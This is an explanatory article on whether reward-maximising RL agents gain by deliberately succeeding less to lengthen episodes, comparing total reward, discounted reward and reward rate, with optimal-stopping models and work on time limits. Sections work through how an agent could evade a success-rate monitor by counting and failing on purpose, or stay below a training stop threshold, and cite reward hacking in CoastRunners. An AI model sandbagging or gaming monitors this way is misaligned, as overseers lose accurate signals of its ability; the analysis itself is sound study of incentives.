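# Should a reward-maximising agent hold back its success to make an episode last? Total reward and reward rate compared

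## What is the question, and what do episode, total reward and reward rate mean?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its task is usually described as collecting as much reward as possible. That description leaves out the period over which reward counts, and in many settings the agent's own behaviour affects how long that period lasts. If success ends a run, and reward stops when the run ends, an agent that maximises reward may seem to have a reason to succeed less often than it could.

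Take a robot arm that tosses balls at a basket. Each ball that goes in earns the arm one point, and a miss earns nothing. The engineers stop the run as soon as three tosses in a row go in, since they take a streak of three as proof that the arm has mastered the task, and they stop it after six tosses whatever happens. Suppose the arm is already so accurate that it misses only when it aims wide. If it sinks every ball, the run ends after three tosses with three points. If it puts the third toss wide and sinks the rest, it gets all six tosses and five points. Should it fail on purpose? (The arm is an invented case, and its numbers come from arithmetic done here.)

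Whether the arm should miss on purpose depends on the exact rule that ends the run, how many points each toss earns, what happens after the run ends, and whether the arm maximises points per run or points per toss. Missing seems better at first because five points is more than three, but changing any one of these details can change the answer.

Designers of AI systems care about this because an agent that gains from a longer run has a reason not to finish its task and to avoid being shut down. An agent can also earn a high reward without finishing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent that could score highly in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by hitting targets along the route, without completing the course.

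### The parts of a run

A *step* is one round of acting and receiving a reward, here one toss and the point or zero that follows it. The arm's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its action in each situation. "Always aim at the centre" is a policy. So is "after two hits in a row, aim wide, unless this is the last toss", the policy that earns five points. To follow it, the arm must know its situation, or *state*, which here consists of the length of its current streak and the number of tosses left. An arm that didn't know how many tosses were left would have to treat toss six like toss three, and could not average more than four points.

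The *success rate* is the chance that the agent succeeds on a given step. The agent partly controls this rate. The accurate arm can choose any rate from 0 to 100 per cent, while a clumsier arm might never get above 60 per cent. *Pacing* means deliberately succeeding less often, or later, than the agent could. "Deliberately" here means that the arm's policy leads it to miss when it could have hit, and doesn't imply that the arm has an inner life.

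An *episode* is a stretch of interaction with a beginning and an end, over which reward adds up. Its length can vary, as in the example Murphy (2025) gives in *Reinforcement Learning* of a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on the chatbot's decisions and the user's replies. For the arm's problem, how the episode ends matters most. In *Gymnasium*, a paper on a standard software library for training environments, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of ending that the library's predecessor had not clearly separated. *Termination* depends on the state the agent has reached, typically success or failure at the task. A *time limit*, or *truncation*, depends only on elapsed time. Towers and colleagues describe it as "The episode could keep going, but we ran out of time".

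The three-in-a-row rule is therefore a termination, and the cap of six tosses is a time limit. Mathematically, termination is a move into an *absorbing* (or *terminal*) *state*, which leads only back to itself and gives zero reward on every further step, so a learning algorithm sets the value of whatever follows a termination to zero. When a time limit truncates the episode, the algorithm instead uses an estimate of the final state's value, because the agent could have kept collecting reward without the limit.

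The *ending probability* is the chance that the episode ends on the current step. Leaving the clock aside, it is zero until the arm has made two hits in a row, and on the next toss it equals the arm's success rate. The puzzle arises because success can end the episode. The arm then loses its *continuation value*, the reward it could still expect if the episode went on. After two opening hits, a third hit earns one point but gives up a continuation value of three, since tosses four, five and six could all go in. The engineers might also attach a *per-step reward*, positive or negative, to every step, such as a penalty of a tenth of a point per toss for wear on the motor.

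### Three ways to add up reward

$r_t$ is the reward on step $t$, and $T$ is the last step of the episode. The outcome may depend on chance, so under each objective below the agent maximises an expected value, the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes.

The *total reward*, or *return*, is the plain sum:

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Many authors, including Murphy, also use "return" for discounted sums, but here it means the plain sum unless a discount is stated. This sum is always well defined for an episode with a guaranteed last step, but it may not be for an endless run. If the rewards alternate +1, −1, +1, −1 forever, the running sum flips between 1 and 0 and never settles. In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) distinguish the total up to a fixed time from the total over an endless run, and they allow only non-negative rewards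 for the endless total so that it always has a value. Even then, the value may be infinite. If the arm had no clock, a policy that misses every third toss would earn infinitely many points, and so would one that misses every second toss, so total reward could not rank them.

The *discounted sum* multiplies each reward by a power of a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number below 1, so that each further step of delay makes a reward worth less:

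$$G_\gamma = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

If the rewards are bounded, this sum is finite even for an endless run. Discounting also makes earlier rewards worth more. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting is optional for a finite task. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that the factor is part of the objective the agent maximises and is unrelated to how many milliseconds a step takes.

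The discount factor can also be interpreted as "a probability of living another step", as Kaelbling, Littman and Moore note in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose every step has a fixed chance $1-\gamma$ of being the last, whatever the agent does. The agent then reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^{t-1}$, and its expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum. An agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ behaves like one that expects to last about 20 steps. So discounting acts like an ending probability that the agent cannot influence, whereas the arm's ending probability depends on where it aims.

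The *reward rate*, or *average reward*, is reward per step over the long run:

$$\rho = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n}\,(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n)$$

This objective can rank the two clockless policies that total reward could not. Missing every third toss earns 2/3 of a point per step, while missing every second toss earns 1/2. The effect of early events on the average fades to zero over time, which is why *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) treats initial conditions as transient. As Kaelbling and colleagues observe, a policy that earns a great deal at the start therefore has the same average as one that does not, if both settle to the same rate. They describe a refinement, *bias optimality*, that breaks such ties by comparing the extra reward earned at the beginning.

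For a run that never ends, *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) scales discounted values by $1-\gamma$, and the best achievable scaled value converges to the best achievable average reward as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For example, the clockless arm that repeatedly hits twice and then misses once has a scaled discounted sum of 0.701 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.670 at $\gamma = 0.99$, approaching its average of 2/3. For an episode that ends, the unscaled discounted sum approaches the total reward instead. A discount factor close to 1 can therefore approximate total reward if nothing follows the episode, or reward rate if the run continues.

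The reward rate depends even more on what happens after an episode ends. If the episode ends in an absorbing state and no new one follows, the long-run average is exactly zero, however many points the agent scored, because a finite total is averaged over endless steps. A rate for episodes therefore makes sense only if new ones follow, and then the time between episodes counts in the denominator too. The simplest assumption is that the engineers reset the arm at once and a new episode begins on the next step.

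On that assumption, the pacing arm's reward sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total of 5. Its discounted sum at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 1 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590, or about 3.88. Its reward rate is 5/6, or about 0.83. The table compares these values with those of the arm that never misses.

| Objective | Miss the third toss (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) | Sink every toss (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 5 | 3 |
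| Discounted sum, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 3.88 | 2.71 |
| Discounted sum, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1.72 | 1.75 |
| Reward rate, immediate restart | 0.83 | 1 |

The deliberate miss scores higher on total reward and on the mildly discounted sum. It scores lower on reward rate and, narrowly, under the steep discount, where a point on toss three counts for more than all three points that a miss would lead to later. The two policies tie at a discount factor of about 0.544, where $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 = 1$.

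Different objectives can favour different choices even when no choice affects how long the run lasts. A survey by Kaelbling and colleagues gives an example with three routes out of a starting state. Its published sums fit a route that gives 2 points per step after two empty steps, one that gives 10 after five, and one that gives 11 after six. Over five steps the totals are 6, 0 and 0, so the 2-point route is best. With endless time and $\gamma = 0.9$ the discounted sums are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the 10-point route is narrowly best. The 11-point route has the highest long-run average. The survey also lists the 10-point route as the best over 1,000 steps, but this looks like a mistake, because with these rewards it totals 9,950 against 10,934 for the 11-point route. All three routes continue for ever, so the rankings differ only because the objectives weigh early and late reward differently.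 In the arm's case the policy also changes how long the episode lasts.

### What an objective favours and what training produces

An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats on the given objective. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a paper from 2019, uses $\Pi^*(R, \gamma)$ for the set of optimal policies for a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. It is a set because several policies may tie for best, and it captures the behaviour that $R$ and $\gamma$ together incentivise. The optimal policies depend on both. For the arm, with the same points and the same stopping rule, the pacing policy is optimal at $\gamma = 0.9$ and sinking every ball is optimal at $\gamma = 0.5$.

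A *learned policy* is whatever policy training actually produces, and it need not be optimal. Training adjusts a policy gradually, using the episodes the agent has experienced. An arm that has never missed after two hits has no data on what would follow a miss there, so it may go on sinking three balls and stopping however long training continues. A skilled agent may also fall short because it has learned to pursue a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that optimising a model for an objective does not guarantee that the model learns to pursue that objective rather than some proxy for it. "Get the ball in the basket" would be a natural proxy for "collect points".

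How much the two kinds of policy usually differ is disputed. *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the strong claim that trained agents do not, in general, optimise reward. It argues that reward shapes the network during training, but that the resulting agent will not come to value the reward signal intrinsically and primarily. A reply, *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, endorses a narrower claim that is easier to defend: running a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily give a system that acts to maximise the reward function. The narrower claim is enough to show that a trained arm may not miss deliberately even if the arithmetic favours it, and that an arm that keeps sinking every ball does not refute the arithmetic.

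Caution is also needed if a trained arm does miss every third toss. It may have a policy that tracks total reward and would adapt if the engineers changed the stopping rule. Or it may have learned to miss because longer episodes happened to bring more points during training, and would keep missing after the rule was removed. The two arms behave identically until someone changes the rule.

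## When does succeeding less often earn more in total?

The ball-tossing arm's result, five points against three, holds only for its particular stopping rule. A simpler agent makes it easier to see under which rules holding back earns more. On each step, this agent picks a success probability $p$ between 0 and a ceiling $p_{\max}$ set by its skill. Full effort means choosing $p_{\max}$ every time. The agent maximises expected total reward, and nothing follows the end of the run. Only the ending rule and the rewards change from one model to the next. The numbers are calculated here unless attributed to a named work.

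### A run of fixed length

Suppose the run lasts $T$ steps and each success earns one point. An agent that keeps the same success probability $p$ throughout earns $pT$ points on average. If the run lasts 100 steps and the highest possible $p$ is 0.8, the agent averages 80 points at that maximum and 40 at half of it. The agent can't change when the run ends, so each success it passes up lowers its total by one point.

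Full effort is still best when the agent doesn't know how long the run will last. If every step has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, whatever the agent does, the run lasts 20 steps on average and the expected total is $20p$. An extra point for every step doesn't change this, because it adds the same amount to every policy's expected total.

Easing off can still earn more in total in a run of fixed length, but for a different reason. If hard tosses overheat the arm's motor and spoil its later tosses, the arm may do best by starting gently. It then gives up some early successes to get more overall.

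### A run that ends at a success, when only success pays

Now suppose the run has no time limit and ends at the first success, which earns the only point. An agent that always picks $p = 0.5$ needs two steps on average, and one that always picks $p = 0.01$ needs a hundred. Both earn exactly one point, because an agent with any fixed success rate above zero eventually succeeds with probability 1. An agent that always picks $p = 0$ earns nothing. If the run instead ends at the $N$th success, with one point for each, every fixed rate above zero earns $N$ points.

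So total reward gives this agent no reason to be slow, and no reason to be quick unless slowness creates a chance that it never succeeds. Suppose its success probability is 1/2 on the first step, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. It is still certain to succeed eventually, so its total is still one point, even though its average waiting time is infinite. If the probability shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent has an even chance of never succeeding, and its expected total falls to half a point.

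A time limit can end the run before the agent has earned all the available reward. If the run ends at the first success, which pays one point, or after $T$ steps, a constant success rate $p$ earns $1-(1-p)^T$ on average, which rises with $p$. Over ten steps, a rate of 0.1 earns 0.65 points, 0.2 earns 0.89 and 0.5 earns 0.999. If the run instead ends at the third success and each success pays one point, ten steps earn 0.99 points at a rate of 0.1 and 2.93 at 0.5. Full effort on every step is strictly best for any agent whose maximum success rate is below 1. An agent that can reach a rate of exactly 1 is an exception, since when one success ends the run, it can idle until the last step and lose nothing.

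A discount factor removes the exception too. At a constant rate $p$, the discounted value of the single success is

$$\frac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)},$$

which also rises with $p$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 0.53 for a rate of 0.1, 0.91 for a rate of 0.5, and 1 for certain success on the first step. A perfect agent that waits until step ten gets only 0.39.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning are trained under a rule close to this one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that the episode ends when the model produces a marker that closes its response, and a reward for the response can follow. The model's own policy therefore determines the length of the episode. If only the final answer earns reward, an extra word helps only by raising the chance that the answer is right. The paper notes that longer responses can do this on complex tasks by giving the model more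 room to reason and correct itself. If a short response is right 60 per cent of the time and a long one 80 per cent, a model that maximises reward writes the long one and succeeds more often, so a long response is not in itself evidence of pacing.

### Pay for every step and a bonus for finishing

The answer changes when every step gives a reward $b$, and a success gives a bonus $R$ and ends the episode. If the agent never succeeds, the episode ends at a time limit. For example, a cleaning robot might earn a point for every minute it runs and ten more when it reports the floor clean.

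Let $V(n)$ be the best expected total with $n$ steps left, so that $V(0)=0$. On the current step the agent collects $b$ whatever it does. With probability $p$ it succeeds, collects $R$ and stops. Otherwise it goes on with $n-1$ steps left, which are worth $V(n-1)$. Hence

$$V(n) = b + \max_{p}\,\bigl[\,pR + (1-p)\,V(n-1)\,\bigr].$$

Rearranging the bracket gives

$$V(n-1) + p\,\bigl(R - V(n-1)\bigr),$$

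and only the second part depends on $p$. If $R$ is larger than $V(n-1)$, each bit of extra effort adds to the total, and the agent should choose its ceiling. If $R$ is smaller, each bit of effort subtracts, and the agent should choose zero. Here $V(n-1)$ is the continuation value, so the agent should refuse success for as long as going on is worth more than the bonus. The expression is a straight line in $p$, so its highest point lies at one end or the other. Nothing in between can do better, and in-between rates match the ends only when the two values are exactly equal.

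Suppose an agent can succeed at will and earns $b=1$ per step, plus a bonus of $R=10$ for success, which ends the episode. With one step left, continuing is worth nothing, so the agent succeeds and $V(1)=11$. With two steps left, continuing is worth 11, more than the bonus of 10, so the agent holds back and $V(2)=12$. Each additional step adds one point. With 100 steps, the agent earns 110 points by waiting until the last step to succeed, compared with 11 for succeeding immediately.

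This is a small instance of *optimal stopping*, the theory of when to end a process whose payoff depends on when it ends. *Dynamic Programming* (2024), a textbook, models the problem with an exit reward for stopping and a continuation reward for each period the process continues. In its example, a firm can close and sell its assets for scrap, and it should do so once the value of continuing falls below the scrap value. The decision maker can only stop or continue. Letting it choose a probability of stopping would not raise its best achievable payoff, because the payoff is linear in that probability.

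When the last step is known, one can solve the problem by working backwards, as the example above did. *Optimal Stopping with Gaussian Processes* (2022) describes the procedure. The process must stop at the final step, so one finds the best rule for the step before it, then the step before that, and so on back to the start. Working backwards also shows what a less skilled agent should do. The table gives the results for $b=1$, $R=10$ and 100 steps.

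| Ceiling $p_{\max}$ | When the best policy tries to succeed | Chance of finishing | Total, best policy | Total, full effort throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | last step only | 100% | 110 | 11 |
| 0.5 | last 3 steps | 87.5% | 107.5 | 12 |
| 0.2 | last 5 steps | 67% | 105.1 | 15 |

In the last column, the least skilled agent earns the most under full effort, because its accidental failures keep the run going. The best policies prolong the run deliberately. Under them, a less skilled agent starts trying a little earlier, since it may need several attempts, but it still accepts a one-in-three risk of not finishing. The textbook describes a similar pattern for an option to buy a share before a fixed date. As the date approaches, the holder should exercise the option at a wider range of prices, because waiting is worth less when fewer dates remain.

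The per-step reward doesn't have to be large. For an agent that can succeed at will, any positive $b$ makes waiting until the last step the best policy, since one more step always brings $b$ and costs nothing. For an agent with a ceiling below 1, solving the recursion shows that it should start trying only when the number of steps left, $n$, is no greater than the smallest whole number that satisfies

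$$(1-p_{\max})^{n} < \frac{b}{b + p_{\max}R}.$$

If the agent's chance of success is capped at 0.5 per step, and it receives a bonus of 10 for succeeding and 0.01 for each step, it should idle for the first 91 of its 100 steps and try to succeed only in the last nine. This is a drastic change in behaviour, but it raises the total only from 10.02 to 10.91. A designer who added the per-step reward as an afterthought might not expect either result. With so small a gain, however, a learning algorithm might never find the idling policy.

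Even when the agent must either succeed or hold back completely on each step, the best time to finish can fall partway through the episode. Suppose each step earns one point and the bonus for finishing starts at 10, then loses 0.1 on the first step of delay, 0.3 on the next, 0.5 on the next and so on. An agent that can succeed at will should finish on step six, for a total of 13.5, because waiting for step seven would add one point but reduce the bonus by 1.1. Looking one step ahead is enough to find the best time to finish here, and it is enough whenever the problem is *monotone*, which *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026) defines as the condition that once stopping is better than waiting one more step, it remains better on every later step. Looking one step ahead fails if the bonus instead drops from 10 to 8 after the first step and then stays there. Finishing at once earns 11 and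 finishing on step two earns 10, so stopping looks best, but finishing on step 100 earns 108.

Without a time limit, an agent that earns a point per step always earns one more point by finishing a step later, and its total is infinite if it never finishes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) state the general version in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, for undiscounted tasks in which chance plays no part. If such a task contains a *loop*, a stretch of behaviour that starts and ends in the same state, with a positive total reward, then no optimal policy ever terminates, because the agent can repeat the loop forever.

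Methods that learn a reward function from preferences between pairs of short clips of behaviour can assign the wrong reward to loops. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the comparison between two clips of equal length, so the preferences don't determine the constant. In a run of fixed length the constant is harmless, because it changes every policy's total by the same amount. When the agent can end the run, the constant may determine whether ending it is worthwhile.

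Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 small grid mazes, using simulated rather than human preferences. They compared two uses of the learned function. One treated it as a reward to add up over the whole run, and the other took the action it scored highest at each step. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which did better from whether the best loop's total reward was positive or negative and whether the true task called for ending the episode. So an unintended loop reward seldom mattered in these mazes, but when it did, its effect was nearly always in the predicted direction.

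### Successes that raise the risk of ending

So far a success has either ended the run for certain or had no effect on its length. Often it does something in between. Suppose each success pays one point, the run has no time limit, and the chance that it ends on the current step is $h(p)$, a function of the success rate. An agent that keeps to a constant rate expects $p$ points on every step it reaches, and it reaches $1/h(p)$ steps on average, including the last. Its expected total is therefore

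$$\frac{p}{h(p)}.$$

Lowering $p$ reduces both the numerator and, if success is dangerous, the denominator. Which falls faster? Differentiating shows that the total rises as $p$ falls exactly when

$$\frac{p\,h'(p)}{h(p)} > 1,$$

that is, when a 1 per cent rise in the success rate raises the ending probability by more than 1 per cent. Economists call the left-hand side an *elasticity*. If it is above 1 at full effort, the agent gains by easing off a little. It is a local test, though, so an agent with an oddly shaped $h$ should compare $p/h(p)$ across the whole range. On a graph of $h$ against $p$, the best rate is where a line from the origin to the curve is flattest.

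Under this condition, a risk that comes from success is not enough to justify pacing. If $h = p/2$, so that each success has an even chance of ending the run, every rate above zero earns two points. If there is also a background risk of 1 per cent per step, so that $h = 0.01 + 0.5p$, a rate of 0.1 earns 1.67 points and a rate of 1 earns 1.96, so full effort is strictly best. A slower agent needs more steps to reach the same number of successes and so faces more background risk, while the risk from each success stays the same. Pacing earns more only if a high success rate is disproportionately dangerous, as it would be if an observer ignored the occasional success but reacted to a streak.

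For example, if $h = 0.01 + 0.99p^2$, a run at full effort ends after one step with one point. The elasticity there is 1.98, which is above 1, so the agent should slow down. The total is highest where the elasticity equals 1, at $0.99p^2 = 0.01$, or $p \approx 0.1$. The run then lasts about 50 steps and earns about 5.0 points. Without the constant 0.01 term, the total would be roughly $1/p$, and the agent could always earn more by slowing down further.

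| Success rate $p$ | Ending probability per step | Average length, no limit | Total, no limit | Total, 10-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.012 | 80.2 | 4.01 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 50.3 | 5.03 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 20.2 | 4.03 | 1.61 |
| 0.36 | 0.138 | 7.2 | 2.60 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.258 | 3.9 | 1.94 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A limit of ten steps changes the best constant rate to about 0.36, which earns about 2.0 points. Holding back gains less because the run can't last beyond ten steps. The rate that was best without the limit now earns 0.92, less than full effort does. An agent that knows how many steps remain can earn more than it would at any constant rate. Working backwards as before gives a rate of about 0.23 on the first step, rising to 1 on the last, for a total of about 2.28. Unlike the agent with a finishing bonus, this one does best at intermediate rates until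 the last step, because the ending probability curves upward with $p$, which makes the payoff nonlinear.

Ecologists use the same ratio for animals that feed under threat from predators. *Dining in danger*, a study that models fish feeding, uses what it calls Gilliam's rule, which measures fitness as an animal's net energy gain divided by its mortality. In a stable environment, this ratio equals the animal's lifetime reproductive output. Energy gain replaces $p$, and the risk of death replaces $h$. *The Many Faces of Fear* gives the rule in inverted form: prey should feed wherever mortality per unit of food is lowest. It gives two examples that fit. Young bluegill sunfish leave open water, where the feeding is better, for safer shallows when largemouth bass are about. Grasshoppers avoid spiders by moving from nutritious grasses to poorer plants.

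These animals accept less food to stay alive longer, as the model predicts, but the observations don't establish that they get the ratio right. A simpler rule such as "keep away from predators" would also move a sunfish into the shallows. Testing the ratio would require measuring both food and risk in each place. The comparison is also loose because the danger to the sunfish depends on where it feeds, and eating less in the same open water might be no safer.

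### A monitor that stops an agent for doing too well

In the basket example, the arm's run ends after three successes in a row. A more realistic rule might depend on the success rate over a longer stretch. Suppose that from step 100 onward, a monitor stops the run as soon as the latest 100 steps include at least 90 successes. Each success earns one point, and the run lasts at most 1,000 steps.

An agent that always succeeds is stopped at step 100 with 100 points. An agent that repeats a 100-step pattern of 89 successes and 11 failures never has more than 89 successes in any window, so it completes all 1,000 steps and earns 890 points. If it knows that step 1,000 is the last, it can succeed there as well and earn 891. No policy can earn more, because each of the first nine blocks of 100 steps can hold at most 89 successes and the last can hold at most 90.

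To get this result, the agent has to count its successes and fail on purpose whenever one more would bring the current window to 90. Lowering its success rate to 89 per cent isn't enough, because with independent successes at that rate, the first window has about a 45 per cent chance of reaching 90. The agent doesn't need perfect skill. One that succeeds 95 per cent of the time when it tries can still avoid the monitor by counting and failing in this way.

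An agent that controls only its average success rate can still gain a great deal by lowering it. For simplicity, suppose the monitor checks ten separate blocks of 100 steps instead of every overlapping window, so that the chance of a block triggering it is a binomial probability. At a constant rate of 0.89 the agent earns about 196 points on average. At 0.80 it earns about 780, close to the best any constant rate can do. Raising the rate from 0.80 to 0.89, an increase of about 11 per cent, multiplies the chance of triggering the monitor in each block by roughly 80, from 0.6 per cent to 45 per cent. A threshold therefore produces an extreme version of the elasticity condition, because a small increase in the rate near the threshold greatly increases the risk of triggering the monitor.

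Some training software can stop training when the agent succeeds. *Callbacks*, a documentation page for the reinforcement-learning library Stable-Baselines3, describes a component that stops training once an agent's mean reward in periodic test episodes reaches a threshold. By default, the library tests the agent on five episodes every 10,000 steps, so the decision can rest on a small sample. Another component stops training after a set number of tests without a new best score. An agent that wanted training to continue would stay below the threshold under the first rule and improve gradually under the second.

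Both components end the training process, not the episode. The agent's total reward for a test episode is the same whether or not training continues afterwards, so an agent that counts only reward in its current episode has no reason to score lower. Holding back would help only an agent that also counts reward in later episodes, a case that a later section discusses.

### What the agent must have

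Even where holding back would earn more in total, an agent can benefit only if it has some knowledge of the rule that ends the run, or habits that happen to fit that rule. The knowledge needed can be extensive. *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* points out that computing the value of continuing generally requires a model of the entire future. The monitor is far easier to handle, because the agent only needs a running count of successes.

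Holding back can also earn more on average when the agent is unsure whether the rule exists. Suppose it gives a probability $q$ to the monitor being on. Repeating the pattern of 89 successes in every 100 steps earns 890 points whether the monitor is on or off. Full success earns 1,000 points if it is off and 100 if it is on, or $1{,}000 - 900q$ on average. The pattern therefore earns more on average once $q$ exceeds about 12 per cent. This threshold is low because holding back loses 110 points if the monitor is off but gains 790 if it is on.

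An agent that knows there is a rule but can't see the clock doesn't know how many of its 100 steps remain, so it has to use a constant success rate. In the model with one point per step and a bonus of ten, its best choice is never to succeed, which earns 100 points. A rate of just 0.01 earns about 70. Without a clock, the agent earns ten points less than it could with one, and the designer's task is never finished.

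The agent also needs control over its failures. An agent that can't choose to fail can't pace itself, even if it clearly benefits from its accidental failures. The control can be crude, as the constant rate of 0.80 shows, but it has to be enough to change the ending probability meaningfully.

Finally, succeeding less often earns more only if the agent can't earn as much in the time after the run ends. A one-off prize that the agent receives whenever the run ends doesn't affect which choice has the higher undiscounted total, because the agent can collect it on the last step as well as on the first. Finishing early helps only if the time saved earns something. Suppose that after a success at step $k$, each of the remaining $100-k$ steps earns $w$ points in some other activity. If stalling gives one point per step and success gives a bonus of ten, finishing at once earns $11 + 99w$, against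 110 for waiting until the last step. At $w = 0.5$, finishing at once earns 60.5, so waiting is still better. At $w = 1$ the two are equal, and above that the agent should finish immediately. For the agent under the monitor, full success becomes better once the time after the stop earns more than about 0.88 of a point per step. If a new run begins at once under the same monitor, full success earns a full point on every step, and the comparison becomes one between total reward and reward rate.

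## How do time limits and the sign of the reward change the best behaviour?

An agent that earns a point per step and a bonus for finishing does best to idle until the last step and then finish. This assumes that the agent knows how much time is left and that each step earns a point instead of costing one. In many training set-ups at least one of these assumptions is false, and the best behaviour can then be to finish early, even though the task looks the same.

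### When the clock is part of the task

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small game to show why the best action depends on the time left. The agent starts in a state where it can stay for no reward or jump for one point. Jumping leads to a trap it can't leave, where it loses a point every step. If the game is limited to ten steps, an agent that jumps at once finishes with −8 points, one that never jumps finishes with 0, and one that jumps on the last step finishes with 1. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left does best by never jumping.

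The time left also determines how much risk is worth taking. In another of their games, a car sits behind a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Waiting moves the car forward one place half the time. Overtaking moves it forward one place 80 per cent of the time, but 10 per cent of the time it causes a collision that ends the episode. Only reaching the exit earns a reward. With unlimited time, a driver who always waits is certain to arrive, while one who always overtakes arrives about 35 per cent of the time. With only nine steps left, always waiting succeeds 0.2 per cent of the time and always overtaking 13 per cent (these percentages are calculated here). So a driver with plenty of time should advance more slowly than it could to avoid a collision, though the longer drive itself adds no reward.

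Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this game with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Agents that received the remaining time as an input learned to adjust their overtaking to the time left and their distance from the exit. Agents without this input learned worse strategies, which varied with the random seed.

Hiding the remaining time from an agent can also corrupt what it learns about its situation. In a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points, an agent loses a point for each move and nothing for staying put. Each episode starts from a random cell and ends when the agent reaches a goal or after three steps. The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates the reward that each action leads to and updates that estimate using the estimate for the next cell. An agent with a separate set of estimates for each number of remaining steps learned the best policy, which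 is to walk to the nearest goal if there is time and otherwise stay put. An agent that could not see the remaining time always walked towards the nearest goal, even when it started too far away to reach it, and so earned −3 where staying put would have earned 0.

The clockless agent goes wrong because it averages updates that contradict each other. When time runs out, the update for a cell assumes that nothing follows. On other steps, it includes the next cell's estimate, which may come from episodes with more time left. Pardo and colleagues' formula for the resulting average gives 49 points for a cell next to the 50-point goal. Applied to cells further out that are no closer to the other goal, it gives about 31 points two moves away, 20 at three and 12 at four. The last figure should be 0, because no agent can make four moves in three steps.

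Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. In episodes of 300 steps, an agent that could see the remaining time hopped along efficiently and then threw itself forward just before the limit, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". It would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but the episode ended before the fall could reduce its reward. The agent without a clock never learned the dive. When trained without discounting, it learned to stand still and collect the bonus. Standing still was not the best policy, since a hopping robot earns the same bonus plus reward for distance. Pardo and colleagues found that hiding the clock made training very unstable when the discount factor was high, which is a likelier explanation than deliberate stalling.

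They also compared PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks, most of them limited to 1,000 steps. Including the remaining time improved results on several tasks, especially without discounting. Agents without it often kept up at first but then stalled, because they reached the time limit more often as they improved. Many of these agents still did reasonably well. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that agents rarely reach the time limit in some tasks and that some observations, such as distance travelled, reveal roughly how much time has passed.

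### When the clock only interrupts training

Designers often want an agent that can keep going indefinitely, and cut training episodes short only to give it more varied experience. The cut-off then isn't part of the task, and the Farama Foundation's tutorial *Handling Time Limits* notes that the agent doesn't know about it.

Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a racing agent that has to complete a set number of laps as quickly as possible. If the lap count is final, the software should mark the end as a termination. A car that crosses the line too fast to make the next corner then loses nothing, because there is no next corner. If the designers simply ran out of time, the software should mark the end as a truncation, and the agent should drive as if the race went on. Suppose braking before the line costs two seconds and a crash after it costs thirty. The agent in the final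 race should not brake, which saves two seconds. The agent in the interrupted race should brake, because not braking would lose it 28 seconds overall. (The numbers are invented here.)

A learning algorithm that treats a time-limit cut-off as a real end wrongly estimates how much a state is worth. Suppose a robot earns one point per step for as long as it keeps hopping, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it can hop forever, its current state is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. If the algorithm treats a cut-off at 200 steps as a real end, it values the same state at 86.6 points at the start, 9.6 with ten steps left and 1 on the last step. A robot that can't observe the time learns some average of these values.

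Pardo and colleagues correct this with *partial-episode bootstrapping*. *Bootstrapping* means updating one estimate with the help of another. After a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, the algorithm moves its estimate towards

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit,}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat v(s')$ is the current estimate of what $s'$ is worth. For the robot with ten steps left, this adds the discounted value of the final state, $0.99^{10} \times 100$ or 90.4 points, to the 9.6 it can still collect, which restores the correct total of 100.

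In the grid with two goals, the correction led the agent to head for the 50-point goal from everywhere, which is best if there is no time limit. A Hopper agent trained with the correction on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. In another task, a ball has to push a cube to a target, which moves somewhere else once the cube reaches it. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000. Agents trained with the correction reached far more targets than agents trained without it.

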